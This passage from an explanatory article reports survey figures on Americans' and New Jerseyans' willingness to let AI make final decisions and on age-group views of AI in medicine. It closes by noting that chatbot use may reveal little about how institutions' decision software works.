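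There are fewer figures on the decisions themselves. Rutgers University's *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey* describes the monitor's summer 2025 survey, in which 7% to 9% of New Jersey adults said they would let AI make the final decision in the same five cases. A larger share of people used AI in New Jersey than in the country as a whole at the time (74% versus 68%), yet the state's residents were about as unwilling to let AI decide as Americans in general were a year later.

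Young adults use chatbots more than any other age group, but they have become more pessimistic about AI in medicine. In the Pew survey, 45% of adults under 30 expected AI to make patients' health worse, up from 29% in 2022. Among people aged 65 or over, who use chatbots least, 42% expected AI to improve patients' health and 26% expected AI to worsen it.

Experience with chatbots may not be very relevant to judging AI that institutions use to make decisions. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes and help with emails can see its answers and notice some of its mistakes. But they don't learn how a bank's software treats a missed payment, and if the software rejects their loan application, they may see only the refusal.
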